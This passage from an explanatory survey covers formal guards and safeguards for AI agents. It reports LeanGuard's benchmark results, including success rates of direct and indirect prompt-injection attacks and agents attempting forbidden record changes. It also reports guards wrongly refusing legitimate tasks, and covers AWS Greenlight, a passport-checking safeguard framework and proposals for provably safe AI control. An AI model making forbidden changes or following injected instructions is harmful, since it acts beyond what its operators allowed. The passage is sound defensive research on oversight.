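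| Attempts that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Calls stopped | none | 983 | 719 |

LeanGuard's zero violation rates follow from its design, because the same rules define a violation and control the gate. They confirm that the gate worked but not that the rules were right. Under the same rules, violations remained in 1.6% of attempts with the rival guard ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate with no guard, and the comparison favours LeanGuard because it uses LeanGuard's own rules.

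The judge read the full policy in English, so it could find violations that the formal rules miss. For instance, it flagged some attempts in which the agent had transferred a customer to a human too early, which no formal rule covers. But it was sometimes wrong, such as when it flagged calls that switched on roaming although the records showed that the phone was abroad. The judge was also the largest of the five models, so it graded some of its own work.

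With feedback, the agents completed 25 fewer of the 1,390 tasks than without a guard, a difference that could be due to chance. The guard also prevented forbidden changes of the kind that agents had attempted at least 28 times without it. Whether the guard is worth using depends on how much worse a forbidden change is than an unfinished task. For example, a wrongly cancelled flight may be worse than many calls to a human agent.

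The loss was larger than average in retail, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while completion rose slightly for the airline and the phone company. In a separate test with one model and four runs per task, retail completion similarly fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. Part of the loss may come from two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, one of which allows only one modification per retail order. These two rules accounted for 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls.

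#### Attacks and wrong refusals

Sankar and colleagues also used DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to make an agent do harm, either directly through its instructions or indirectly through data that it reads. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything. The rates across all five models were:

| | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
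|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

Telecom tasks seldom required changes to records, so the guard did not reduce task success there, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, finance and law, no legitimate task succeeded. The guard applied its rules correctly, since nobody had given the agents permission to book a flight or place a trade. These results therefore overstate how well a usable policy would protect a company. A policy that allowed some bookings would let more tasks succeed, but perhaps also more attacks.

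Of the 1,918 legitimate cases that agents solved only without the guard, 992 were medical cases in which LeanGuard had refused to let the agent register the patient. In another 810, the first obstacle was a lack of permission or approval for some other change. In 67, it was a call whose effect LeanGuard could not determine, such as an order to buy shares at the market price, where the total cost is unknown until the trade happens.

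LeanGuard allowed no call that changed a record in any of the 289 attacks that succeeded despite it. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong figure for a bill. A guard on tool calls does not check the agent's answers, so a company also needs checks on those. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, recommend formal rules for both answers and actions.

#### Correcting a refused call

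A refusal is more useful if the agent can learn from it. With feedback, the agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the actions that LeanGuard had refused, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. Most refused actions still came to nothing, partly because many were not worth rescuing. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 refusals under the policy by what would have fixed them:

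| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy does not allow the action | 153 |

When only the values in a proposed call are wrong, Lean can look for values that the policy allows without using the language model. Suppose that an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70 more. Lean goes through a short list of alternatives and tries to prove that the policy allows each one. The largest amount for which it finds a proof is 40, so it returns the corrected call with that proof. Somebody must first specify which changes respect the user's wishes, since a smaller purchase may be useless to a customer who needs all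 70 units.

The search found a permitted correction for 88 of the 252 refusals, in a median time of two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it was to pay for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The search ran only after the experiments, so no agent received these corrections. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the same correction itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The agents that corrected themselves may have been doing better on the task overall, so the comparison does not show that supplying the corrections would help as much.

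### Proving a property of the whole policy

LeanGuard checks a call when an agent proposes it. A shop may also want to know, before any agent starts work, whether its rules could ever permit a refund larger than the price. Suppose that it has two permits:

- Permit 1: the agent may refund up to $50.
- Permit 2: if the item is damaged, the agent may refund up to its full price.

An SMT solver can look for values for the price, refund amount and item condition such that a permit applies and the amount exceeds the price. It finds an undamaged kettle with a price of $40 and a refund of $50, which Permit 1 allows. The shop then adds "but no more than the price" to Permit 1. The solver now reports that no such values exist, which proves the property for every price and amount, whereas ordinary tests could cover only some of them.

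The two kinds of check need different information:

| | Checking one call | Checking the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | before each call | before the policy takes effect |
| What it needs | the call and the current records | the rules and a property to prove |
| Result | the call is allowed or refused | a proof, a counterexample or no answer |

Even with a proof about the whole policy, a program still has to check each call to enforce the rules. The proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to state. For example, if a shop proves that its policy never allows a refund above the price, the policy might still allow a refund to the wrong person.

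#### NVIDIA's policy prover

The chip company NVIDIA uses this approach in OpenShell, software that runs agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited access to files and networks. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell denies access by default and enforces its policy outside the agent's process, where the model's output cannot influence it. Formal verification of the policy is a separate component. The developer zredlined (2026) submitted code for it in April that uses the solver Z3 to check whether a sandbox policy lets data leave the sandbox, and whether it lets the agent write where the policy's author meant it only to read.

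The guide *Policy Prover* describes a program that turns the policy into constraints and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any concrete values make a dangerous property true. This helps because rules that look reasonable to a reviewer when read alone can interact in ways that are hard to see. For example, one rule may make the whole file system read-only while another adds a folder that the agent can write to.

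The same method can test a change to an agent's permissions. Comparing the old and new files shows which lines changed, but not what access the new lines allow when combined with the rest. If Z3 finds no way for data to leave under the old policy but finds one under the new policy, the change created it. A person then has to decide whether this was intended, since some agents need to send data out, such as one that emails reports to customers.

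### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A policy can pass both kinds of check and still allow harm through a series of calls. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $30 for the $40 kettle and later refunds another $30. Neither refund exceeds the price, but together they exceed it by $20. A proof that no single refund exceeds the price does not rule this out.

Amazon's policy language Cedar evaluates each request on its own and gives the same answer to the same request, whatever has happened before (InfoQ, 2026). This makes its decisions easy to audit and reason about, but it is a limitation for agents, because many of their rules concern the order or the sum of several actions. For example, a company may want an agent to obtain approval before acting, to keep a total below a limit, or to stop contacting outsiders once it has read confidential data.

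AWS has therefore extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to the history of a session. A request still needs a permit, and a forbid still overrides it, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. AWS also says that every valid Cedar policy is a valid Dogwood policy, so a company can add conditions on history only where it needs them.

For the kettle, the rule would allow a refund only if the total so far plus the new amount does not exceed the price. The second $30 then fails, because 30 + 30 is more than 40. To prove that the total never exceeds the price, nobody has to try every series of refunds. The proof has two steps:

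1. At the start, the total is zero, which is no more than the price.
2. If the total is no more than the price before a refund, the rule ensures that this is also true afterwards.

The property therefore holds after any number of refunds. The proof assumes that the recorded total includes every payment, even one whose outcome is still unknown. LeanGuard satisfies this assumption by counting each call against its limit as soon as it allows it, and keeping it in the count even if the result never arrives.

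### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview in December 2026, combines checks on individual calls with an analysis of the rules. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how a company uses it:

1. The company selects material such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls.
2. A language model drafts rules from this material.
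3. Automated reasoning flags conflicts between the rules, and ways for the agent to reach resources outside its approved access.
4. The company sees which scenarios and which recorded calls each proposed rule would block, then accepts or rejects it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to a gateway or a sandbox outside the agent, which checks every tool call.

The default is to deny access to all tools and network destinations. The gateway belongs to AgentCore, Amazon's platform for agents, whose policy service uses Cedar and Dogwood. A company can also write Cedar policies there directly, or have a language model translate them from English. AWS says a program then checks the translation by symbolic reasoning. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes Amazon as saying it uses Lean to prove the policy language correct. Like LeanGuard's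 theorem, this proof covers only how the system applies a policy, so a company can still write a bad one.

AWS says in a Chinese-language press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, that its Greenlight product is based on mathematical proof and ensures that agents always stay within set boundaries, so businesses can let them run on their own.

The analyst Frank Dickson points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that enforcing rules outside the agent is not new. He sees the main advance in the analysis done before the rules take effect. A solver checks whether any order in which the agent could call its tools would break a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Millward (2026) likewise reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight searches for combinations of access that could allow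 unintended actions.

The guarantee has conditions, which Dickson credits Amazon's documentation with stating. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Some checks are inconclusive. The access analysis covers only the gateway that the company names and does not rule out that the agent can access another. The "always" in Amazon's claim therefore applies only within the formal rules and while these conditions hold.

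Writing the rules may be harder than proving things about them. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that the security, legal and finance departments first have to agree on what the rules should be. A limit on refunds is easy to make precise, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers still needs a person. Dickson adds that many companies' rules exist only in the memories of long-serving employees, or as exceptions that nobody wrote down. He says that mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent, but not that it is right.

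Unwritten exceptions are especially a problem under default deny, because each one becomes a wrong refusal. People could approve every step instead, but Bellamkonda observes that they eventually start to miss things. Companies can find some wrong refusals before enforcing a rule. Greenlight tests proposed rules against recorded calls, and AgentCore has a mode that logs what a rule would decide without enforcing it. If the log shows that a new rule would have refused a hundred refunds last week, the shop can review them before any customer is affected. The log cannot include kinds of request that no customer has made yet, so some wrong refusals will appear only once the rule is in force.

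## The passport example: when a system may rely on an earlier check

Many permissions depend on an earlier step, such as a customer's confirmation, and something may have changed since then. Alglave and Cousot give the example of a user, Oma, who is renewing a passport with the help of an AI agent. The agent checks her picture and her form, Oma confirms the draft, and the agent records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits the form. The record of the successful check stays in the agent's context, which is the text the model receives with each request. The record is still accurate, but it concerns the old draft.

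Tests give little reason to count on a model to notice the edit and disregard the old check. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later observation makes an earlier memory out of date without openly contradicting it. The best model tested was right 55.2% of the time. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) prompts containing both an old note and the current value. The three larger models ignored a note that was plainly old. When cues such as a later date made the note look current, the largest model followed it in up to 100% of cases.

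In Alglave and Cousot's framework, a safeguard makes this decision instead of the model. The safeguard is a program that checks each proposed step before the system takes it, and decides based on explicit knowledge and a record of past events.

### Three knowledge bases

The framework keeps three knowledge bases apart:

| Knowledge base | Contents in the passport example | What a positive result means |
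|---|---|---|
| Universal | The accepted rules for renewing a passport and the facts of Oma's case | The claim is justified |
| Source-derived | What programs have extracted from official guidance, scans and forms | The sources yield the claim, or a group of claims that includes it |
| Effective | The messages in the current context, with rules for deriving more messages | The message is available to the agent |

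All three use the format P/c and the four statuses. A statement is positive if the rules yield it but not its negation.

The effective base includes every message in the context as a fact, so a message normally counts as positive there just because it is in the context. An agent that consulted only this base would believe anything it had once written down.

The universal base is the standard for the lower and upper bases, but it may be impossible to write out in full. An application can then use those two to approximate it. The lower base must yield only justified claims, and the upper base must yield every justified claim. If the lower base yields a claim and the upper base does not yield its negation, the claim is positive in every knowledge base between the two.

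Suppose officials all agree that a picture with a plain background is valid but disagree about whether glasses make it invalid. The agreed rule goes into both bases and the disputed rule only into the upper one. A picture with a plain background is then settled as "valid" if the applicant isn't wearing glasses. If the applicant is, the upper base also yields "not valid", so the status remains open.

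### When a claim is reliable

A message makes a claim reliably if it meets five conditions:

1. The message asserts the claim.
2. The message is positive in the effective base.
3. The claim is positive in the universal base.
4. The item that represents the claim is positive in the source-derived base.
5. That item supports this particular claim.

The first condition matters because a message can be about several things, and the application has to specify which of them the message states. In the example, "the readiness checks passed" means only that the app's own checks succeeded for the current draft. Oma's permission for the app to submit her application needs a separate message or event. The fifth condition matters when one stored item stands for several claims, as the thumbnail described below does.

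Alglave and Cousot apply the conditions to a small instance with two successive drafts, d0 and d1. The universal base has the same rule for each draft d:

- {PictureOK(d), FormComplete(d), Confirmed(d)} / Ready(d)

Its facts include all three premises for d0 and none for d1, so it yields Ready(d0) but neither Ready(d1) nor its negation. The sources give the same results. The context contains three messages, which record that d0's picture passed, that its form is complete and that Oma has confirmed it. The effective base has two rules for them:

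- {picture passed, form complete, draft confirmed} / "d0 is ready"
- {picture passed, form complete, draft confirmed} / "d1 is ready"

The second rule is wrong on purpose. It derives a result about d1 from checks on d0, as a program might do if it lost track of which draft a check belonged to. The effective base alone cannot expose the mistake, because it yields both messages:

| Claim | Effective base | Source-derived base | Universal base | Reliable? |
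|---|---|---|---|---|
| d0 is ready | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| d1 is ready | positive | unknown | unknown | no |

The framework also labels each failure. This one is an "unsupported assertion" because the universal base leaves the claim open. If the universal base had yielded that d1 was *not* ready, the label would be "refuted assertion". The label helps whoever repairs the system, because a refuted claim is wrong, while an unsupported one may only need another check.

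#### One component, two outputs

The instance also contains a toy neural component that can return either "d0 is ready" or "d1 is ready" from the same context, just as a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The component turns the context into the number 0, maps 0 to either 0 or 1, and turns the result into one of the two messages. The safeguard accepts "d0 is ready" and rejects "d1 is ready". It checks each output separately, so it needs no estimate of how often the component is right.

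### Five checks before a step

A reliable claim is not enough to justify an action. The draft may be ready although Oma has not approved it, or the evidence may have expired. Before a step that the system controls, the safeguard therefore makes five checks:

1. **Validity.** The message that goes with the step has a defined meaning and makes only reliable claims. (A step may also carry a special message that makes no claim.)
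2. **Required claims.** For every claim that the policy requires at this point, a reliable message exists.
3. **Witnesses.** For every claim that needs evidence, the step cites an earlier event that established it, and no later event has invalidated that evidence.
4. **Authority.** The necessary approvals are on record, such as Oma's confirmation of this draft.
5. **Actuation.** The policy permits the requested change to the world, and the proposed new state is the one that this change produces.

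The safeguard accepts a step only if it passes all five. Three steps from the instance show how the checks differ:

| Check | The app marks d0 as ready | The neural component proposes "d1 is ready" | After the edit, the app marks d1 as ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | pass | fail | fail |
| Required claims | pass | pass | fail |
| Witnesses | pass | pass | fail |
| Authority | pass | pass | fail |
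| Actuation | pass | pass | pass |

In the first column, the step cites four events: Oma's choice of a UK renewal, the picture check, the form check and her confirmation. All four concern d0, and nothing has invalidated them.

The neural component's message only proposes a conclusion and changes nothing, so the policy requires no witnesses or approval for it. The message's only fault is that its claim is unsupported.

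The third column shows the state after Oma's edit, which a service has observed and added to the record. The app now tries to mark d1 as ready, citing the four old events. The edit has made the form check stale, and d1 has no picture check, form check or confirmation of its own. Only the actuation check passes, because d1 is the current draft. The safeguard may report any true reason, and in the example it reports the stale form evidence. Before the safeguard can accept the step, the app must check the new picture and form, and Oma must confirm the new draft.

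#### Stale evidence and true claims

Every earlier claim remains true after the edit. The form for d0 was complete, and the universal base still contains that fact. The framework therefore records separately which events still count as evidence for a later step.

A claim can also be true without any evidence on record. Oma's new picture is fine, and after the edit the universal base contains PictureOK(d1). The safeguard still requires a picture check for d1, because no event in the record shows that anybody checked the picture.

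*EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that similarly grades the evidence for each fact as proven, partial or unknown, and marks the fact as fresh or stale in a separate field. If any fact used in a derivation is stale, even one with strong evidence, the program rejects the query and lists what has to be rebuilt. Nothing a language model writes can enter the memory as proven.

A simpler safeguard might look only for a pattern in the event log: a picture check, a form check and a confirmation, with no edit after them. Alglave and Cousot include such a pattern check and prove that, under stated conditions, it accepts every readiness step that passes the witness check. But it also accepts some steps that the witness check rejects. For example, if no edit is on record, it accepts a request to mark d1 as ready based on d0's checks, because it compares the names of events but not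 the drafts they belong to.

#### From five checks to a policy

Whoever sets up the application has to show that the policy permits every step that passes the five checks, since the checks themselves do not define what the policy allows. This is easy in the passport example because the policy for marking a draft as ready consists of the witness check.

If this condition holds, the safeguard is sound, and the event records match what the components did, then the policy allows every step the system takes in any run. The proof uses the fact that a run can first break the policy only at a step the system controls, where the safeguard can stop it. The system doesn't control Oma's own edits and can only take them into account afterwards.

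### Two scans, one thumbnail

The source-derived base may contain less detail than the original documents. Suppose Oma has a clear scan and a blurred scan of her old passport, and the digits the app needs are readable only in the clear one. The app reduces both scans to the same thumbnail. The statements "the clear scan is usable" and "the blurred scan is usable" then have the same representation in the source-derived base.

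In the finite instance, a message about the thumbnail is reliable if it contains the claim that the clear scan is usable. The same claim about the blurred scan is unsupported. The thumbnail can support the claim about the clear scan only because nothing else in the instance produces it. If the app also processed a blurred scan, the same thumbnail could come from either scan, and the app would have to store the two scans separately or leave the claim unsupported.

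Merging claims can also create a contradiction. Suppose the sources establish that the clear scan is usable and the blurred scan is not. These facts are compatible, but the merge turns them into "the thumbnail is usable" and "the thumbnail is not usable". A contradictory status therefore does not always mean that the original facts conflict.

Merging can even create conclusions, because it can connect rules that were separate. Take two rules for pictures:

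- {picture observed} / candidate picture
- {picture checked} / picture usable

From an observed picture, the rules yield only a candidate. Now suppose that the app's interface displays both candidates and checked pictures as "picture present", and the program stores only that status. The rules become:

- {picture observed} / picture present
- {picture present} / picture usable

The program can now derive that any picture it has observed is usable, although nobody has checked it. Every derivation is correct under the merged rules, so a checker that replayed one would find no error.

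#### The stability condition

Developers can test for this second problem before they merge anything by replacing each premise of a rule with a claim that the merge treats as the same. A set of rules is *stable* under the merge if, for every rule and every such replacement, the original rules still let us derive the rule's conclusion, or a claim that the merge treats as the same, from the new premises.

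The picture rules fail because "candidate picture" can replace "picture checked" in the second rule, but the original rules don't let us conclude anything from a candidate picture, including that it is usable.

The readiness rule would also fail if the app stopped numbering its drafts. Each of its three premises can come from d0 or d1, which gives eight combinations. With numbered drafts, the rule yields readiness only for the two combinations that take all three premises from the same draft, and the six that mix drafts yield nothing. Without the numbers, the merged rule would yield "ready" from an old picture check, a new form check and an old confirmation, although neither draft had passed all three.

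Alglave and Cousot prove that a merge adds no conclusions, whatever the starting facts, if and only if the rules are stable under it. For a finite set of rules, a program can check stability by trying every combination of stand-ins for each rule's premises. If each premise has at most *k* stand-ins and each rule has at most *a* premises, the check needs at most *kᵃ* closures per rule. The bound on the total grows exponentially with *a* but only in proportion to the number of rules.

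Data often loses detail twice, for example when a program extracts it and again when the program selects what to put in the context. If the first merge is stable, developers can test the combined merge using only the rules that the first merge produced. This helps when the people who build the second stage never see the original rules.

No rule in the instance mentions the scans, so the rules are stable under that merge, but merging can still make two compatible facts about the scans contradict each other. If stable rules yield a merged claim, stability guarantees that at least one of the original claims follows from the facts, but the result does not show which one.

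#### The coarsest merge that preserves chosen answers

An application that needs exact answers to only a few questions can discard every distinction that never affects those answers. Alglave and Cousot show that there is always one best way to do this. The application specifies the questions and the claims that are candidates for merging. Two of these claims may share a representation if, whatever other facts are available, adding one gives the same answers as adding the other. Their negations must meet the same condition.

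Merging all the qualifying pairs preserves every chosen answer, including which of the four statuses it has. This is the coarsest merge that preserves the answers, meaning that any other such merge keeps at least as many distinctions.

Suppose the app has a second way of checking a picture, and either check is enough to establish that the picture is usable. If the only question is whether the picture is usable, the two checks can share a single status, "checked", because they always lead to the same answer. A candidate picture needs a separate status because, with no other facts available, being a candidate doesn't show that the picture is usable.

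This merge can be safe for the chosen question without being stable. If each check issues its own certificate, replacing one check with the other produces the wrong certificate, so the stability test fails even though the answer about usability remains exact. If a later step depends on a particular certificate, the developers have to add that certificate to the questions, and the method then keeps the two checks separate.

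#### How hard it is to find

A program can find the coarsest merge by comparing the answers for every possible set of facts. The passport instance has 22 claims, counting negations, so there are 2²² (about 4.2 million) sets to compare. Adding one more claim and its negation multiplies that number by four, so this method soon becomes impractical.

If no rule has more than one premise, the program can use a much faster method. Every conclusion then comes from an axiom or a single starting fact, so the program needs to compute only one closure per claim, or 22 closures for an instance of 22 claims. The total time is polynomial in the size of the input.

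When rules have two premises, a claim may matter only in combination with others, and deciding whether a single pair of claims may merge is coNP-complete. One set of facts that leads to different answers is enough to show that the pair must stay separate, but a program can confirm that the pair may merge only by ruling out all such sets. A fast method that always works exists only if P = NP, which would mean that many other hard problems have fast methods too. The proof translates a formula of propositional logic into rules such that two particular claims may merge exactly when no assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

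The problem is just as hard when no chain of rules leads back to its own start, and when there is only one question and one pair. The readiness rule has three premises, so we can't expect a realistic application to be the easy case. The application can still keep more distinctions than it needs, which takes more storage but doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Edits that nobody recorded

The safeguard refused the edited draft because a service had observed the edit. Suppose instead that Oma changes the form just before the app marks d0 as ready, and nothing records the change. The event record is then the same as if she had done nothing, and all the evidence in it appears to be current. The right decision depends on a fact that is missing from the record:

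| | Current draft | Readiness service observes | Edit observer observes | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | d0 | nothing | nothing | accept |
| Unrecorded edit | d1 | nothing | an edit | refuse |

In the second row, the actuation check should fail, because the app would be marking d0 as ready when the current draft is d1. But if the safeguard has only the readiness service's observations, it can't distinguish the two situations and must give the same answer in both. A safeguard that must never accept wrongly therefore has to refuse in both, even when Oma has changed nothing. More computing power or a better model would not help, because the observations don't show which situation it is in.

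Alglave and Cousot prove the general result. A safeguard can accept every acceptable step and no others if and only if no two possible situations give it the same observations but call for different decisions. When this condition fails, the best sound safeguard works as follows:

1. It lists the situations that are possible given the event record.
2. It groups those that give the same observations.
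3. It accepts a step only if the step would be acceptable in every situation in the group.

If nobody knows exactly which situations are possible, developers can use a longer list that is certain to include them all. The safeguard stays sound, but it may refuse more often.

The same limit applies to the reasons for a refusal. If a group contains both acceptable and unacceptable situations, the safeguard can withhold permission but cannot truthfully report to Oma which check failed, because perhaps none did. It may give a reason only if it is true in every situation in the group.

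The remedy is to observe more. In the example, adding the edit observer separates the two rows, so the safeguard can decide correctly and explain its refusal. In a larger system, each service separates some pairs of situations, and together the services must separate every pair that calls for different decisions. Checking whether a given selection of services does this is easy, but deciding whether some selection of a given size is sufficient is NP-complete, because it amounts to the problem of covering a set with as few subsets as possible.

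#### Unannounced changes in a benchmark

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, measured how much damage such changes can do by testing agents on tasks in simulated apps. In one example, an agent pays back a friend whose account it looked up by phone number, and stores the account in its memory. Later, the number passes to somebody else without any notification. When the agent next gets the same request, it finds its note and pays a stranger.

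Each task ran six times, and the data changed without notice after the third. One version of the agent simply reused its notes. Another stored the premises of each note in the form of database queries with their expected results. Before using a note, a program ran the queries again, and if a result had changed, the agent solved the task afresh. A third version had no memory. On 700 tasks, the results after the change were:

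| | Correct | Actions on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses its notes | 18.4% | 143 |
| Checks the premises first | 70.6% | 1 |
| No memory | 68.9% | 1 |

Before the change, the agent that reused its notes was right 83.4% of the time and the one that checked the premises 80.7%, so checking lowered accuracy only slightly. After the change, checking also cost 25.7% less per success than working without a memory. When only irrelevant records changed, the program rejected none of the 3,271 valid notes.

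These results depend on choosing the right queries. People had written programs to construct the queries for the 700 tasks. A language model wrote the queries for 87 other tasks, of kinds these programs did not cover. Accuracy on those tasks after the change was 55.9%, still 19.1 percentage points higher than with reusing notes.

The queries can also miss a change. For example, to confirm which song in a large library has the most plays, a program would have to read every entry. Ren and Zhang therefore also use a test that reads less data: the list of entries and the values of only the top few. If a song far down the list rises to first place, this test returns the same results as before, and the agent relies on an outdated answer. The program cannot distinguish this case from one in which nothing has changed, so it cannot handle both correctly unless it reads more of the data.

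### What the proofs and tests cover

Alglave and Cousot used three tools, each for a different part of the work.

Lean checks formal versions of the theorems, except for two of the results on merging. The fast method for one-premise rules and the hardness result for two premises have only ordinary written proofs.

The solver Z3 checks the finite instance by showing that 110 judgments, verdicts and reasons for rejection cannot be false, given 67,674 basic statements that encode the instance. No program checks that this encoding matches the instance in the paper.

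An OCaml library runs the checks. It computes closures, statuses and the five acceptance checks, and releases an action only after a step has passed. It then checks the state again immediately before the action and issues a single-use permission. The library does not construct the coarsest merge. In one test, it received two requests to export a passport form as a PDF. For the second request, somebody had edited the draft after Oma's confirmation. Both requests had the necessary permission and fitted the event patterns. The library carried out the first request and refused the second. The edited draft failed another check as well as the one for current evidence, so the test does not isolate the effect of stale evidence.

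Another test compared the full set of checks with weaker ones on three valid and five invalid cases:

| Check | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Event pattern only | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Permission and accurate event record only | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| All checks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

When the researchers removed any one of the five acceptance checks, the other four still rejected every invalid case, so the cases do not show that each check is necessary. The checks took a median of 93 microseconds for a record of 304 events, not counting the time to prepare the data.

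The researchers wrote these cases themselves, no live model took part, and the passport app has no connection to a government service. The tests confirm that the program follows the definitions. They do not measure how often it would wrongly refuse or accept a step in a deployed system, or how many users would finish their applications. Measuring those would require a trial with a real model, real documents and unplanned edits.

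#### What the application must supply

Every guarantee also depends on information that the framework takes as given:

- the facts and rules about passports, or reliable lower and upper approximations
- the sources, and what each item extracted from them supports
- what each message means and asserts
- how the components behave, and how the world can change without them
- which steps need evidence or approval, and which events make evidence stale

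It is easy to leave something out of the last item. In the passport example, a single entry specifies that the edit invalidates the form check. When Alglave and Cousot deleted it from the Z3 version, exactly the three judgments that depend on it failed. If a developer forgot such an entry, the old form check would still look current. In the example, the safeguard would still not mark d1 as ready, because d1 has no checks of its own. In an app that did not number its drafts, the old checks would seem to apply to the edited form, and the safeguard could mark it as ready.

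## Proposals to prove AI systems safe, and the limits of proof

The passport safeguard checks whether a step is permitted, but doesn't verify its assumptions about how the world can change. Some researchers want a program to prove what an AI system's action would do to the world before the system takes it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only this approach can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The AI would supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and a program would check the proof, so nobody would have to understand how the AI works.

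In 2024, David Dalrymple, Omohundro and others turned the idea into a framework called guaranteed safe AI. Nora Ammann, who defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), describes three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of an AI's output.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification.

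Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a vaccine store, and the safety specification is that the temperature never rises above 8°C. The world model contains a rule in the format P/c:

- {temperature at most t, cooling off for the next hour} / temperature at most t + 2 during that hour

The thermometer shows 4.5°C and may be wrong by half a degree, so the temperature is at most 5°C. Because electricity is expensive, the AI proposes to switch the cooling off for two hours. Applying the rule twice shows that the temperature could reach 9°C, so the verifier cannot prove the plan safe and rejects it. If the cooling is off for only one hour, the temperature can reach at most 7°C, and the verifier accepts the plan.

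A permission rule like LeanGuard's could also cap the break at one hour, but somebody would have to work out that cap in advance. Here, the program derives it from the temperature at the time.

A guarantee need not be a plain yes or no. Ammann distinguishes three strengths:

- a proof that something never happens, such as two subsystems running at the same time
- a proof of a limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that the store gets too warm
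- a proof that a calculation would reach a valid limit if it ran long enough, although its current estimate may be wrong

None of these proofs is about the neural network inside the AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI does not need to verify the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an exception for very small networks. In what he calls a toy example, a program extracted the algorithm that a network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python, and the researchers then proved that the Python code adds any numbers correctly.

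### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on the approach, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, sets out a revised plan in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Three parts of the original plan have changed:

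| Original plan | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Train specialised AI to use the programme's tools | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to the tools themselves | General AI models were improving faster than expected |
| Fund a second round of physical applications | Dropped in favour of cybersecurity | The need there is more urgent |
| Build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper | Make society more resilient instead | Timely international agreement has become less likely |

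Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the teams that applied to train specialised AI, because he expected general models to acquire the same abilities soon. The physical applications were also meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says has proved false.

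One funded team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes those people described. It is now working with companies on applications. Other teams are building an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models and proofs at once. Its database would store a theorem only with a valid proof. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In 2026, ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical software, and other teams to attack it.

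The software part of the proposal has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme. Its formally verified components, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. However, the 2026 thesis mostly describes aims and gives no example of a finished system in which AI controls a physical process under a proven guarantee. The move to cybersecurity also means the next results will come from the easier part of the proposal because, unlike a vaccine store, software follows exact rules.

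In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter objected that the framework was less than a year old. That objection is weaker now that the framework is two and a half years old.

### Modelling the physical world

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates both proposals, collects doubts about provable safety. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised.

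Andrew Dickson's objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is more practical. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

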